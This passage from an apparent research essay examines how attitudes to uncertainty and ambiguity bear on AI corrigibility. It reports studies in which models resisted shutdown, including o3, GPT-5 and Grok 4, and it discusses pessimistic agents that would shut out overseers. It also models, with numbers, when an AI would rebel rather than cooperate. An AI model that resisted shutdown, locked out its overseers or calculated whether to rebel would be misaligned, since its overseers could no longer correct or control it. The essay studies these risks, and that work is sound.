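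The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them to allow the shutdown and explaining how to comply.

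Thorstad reasonably warns against drawing broad conclusions from one task, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The researchers had also asked the models to finish the problems, which gave them an obvious reason to continue. Nothing in the task would have made an agent that plans for the worst case reverse its plan, so we can learn little from the results about agents that want to bind their later selves.

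An agent's reason for resisting correction matters because some remedies require it to forgo gains. Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths, so that they won't try to prolong their own operation. Thorstad describes an agent that can collect coins for two time steps, or press a button to get three more steps. The trained agent randomizes between the two lengths however many extra coins the longer one offers, so it sometimes gives those coins up. An urn agent that only wants to control its later bet would need a finer lock or a different update rule, and neither requires forgoing gains in this way.

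### What worst-case learners have done so far

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented an infra-Bayesian agent, which keeps counting forgone payoffs when it updates. With a single prior, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner. They also gave it Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an extra 1 behind. The agent correctly left the 1 whenever the predictor was more than 55 per cent accurate.

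In another test, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms of a slot machine. One arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. It would have kept doing so even if the first arm had paid better for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior on the grounds that an adversary might control the odds. But an agent that viewed its overseers this way would never learn from their record that it could trust them.

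A further test measured how much reward an agent gives up through such caution. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in a risky world the better arm sometimes lost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median loss compared with the best policy |
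|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a correctly informed Bayesian and far better than a badly misinformed one. In mostly safe worlds, it did much worse. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so a loss of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls, compared with one for the Bayesian.

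These experiments did not test commitment, shutdown or modification, and Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work. In theory, an infra-Bayesian agent facing the urn with overseers would bet on blue without a lock, so it would gain nothing by binding itself. It would still want to shut out overseers who might secure anything from 0.4 to 1, because it remains pessimistic even though its update rule removes the inconsistency.

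### Do language models avoid ambiguity?

Some language models prefer known odds, but no published study appears to link this preference to commitment or to resisting change. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered small open models a prize for drawing a red ball from either an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or one with 50 balls in unknown proportions. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show. One model appeared to be an exception, but its choices mostly followed the order in which the options were listed.

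This is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it seems. Both urns offered the same prize, so an indifferent model could always choose the known one without losing anything. A model with a single prior that expected fewer red balls in the unknown urn would make the same choice. Ruling this out would also require offering a bet on black. The preference was also easy to change. Two of the models became less averse to the unknown urn when Tak and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to represent sadness.

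Prompts can also affect models' answers. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that telling models to act as rational investors who use expected utility made their answers to the study's questions modestly more rational. They also asked older models six questions about preferences, including one based on Ellsberg's work. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six, and the earlier Claude 2 to only one.

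Newer models have become more consistent when they know the odds. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a smaller guaranteed amount. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 was almost exactly risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. But a model can be risk-neutral and still avoid ambiguity. Qwen3-4B, which Tak and colleagues tested, closely followed expected value when it knew the odds but strongly preferred the urn with known odds.

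The closest research linking attitudes to uncertainty with defiance of humans concerns risk rather than ambiguity. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to value a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. They hope that a misaligned but risk-averse AI would accept a modest payment to cooperate instead of gambling on a rebellion. In their main tests, models chose between gambles that represented cooperating and rebelling. The training made models more risk-averse, but it also increased their preference for immediate rewards. The target preferences follow expected utility theory, so an agent that had them and updated by Bayes' rule would have no reason to lock in its future choices.

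Ambiguity aversion could make such deals easier or harder. Suppose a rebellion would yield a utility of 1 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7, and cooperation would yield 0.3 if people keep their promise. If the promise is certain to be kept, a worst-case agent values rebellion at 0.1 and cooperates, while an agent that uses the middle of the range values rebellion at 0.4 and rebels. But if the worst-case agent thinks the chance of people keeping their promise could be as low as 0.2, it values the deal at only 0.06 and rebels.
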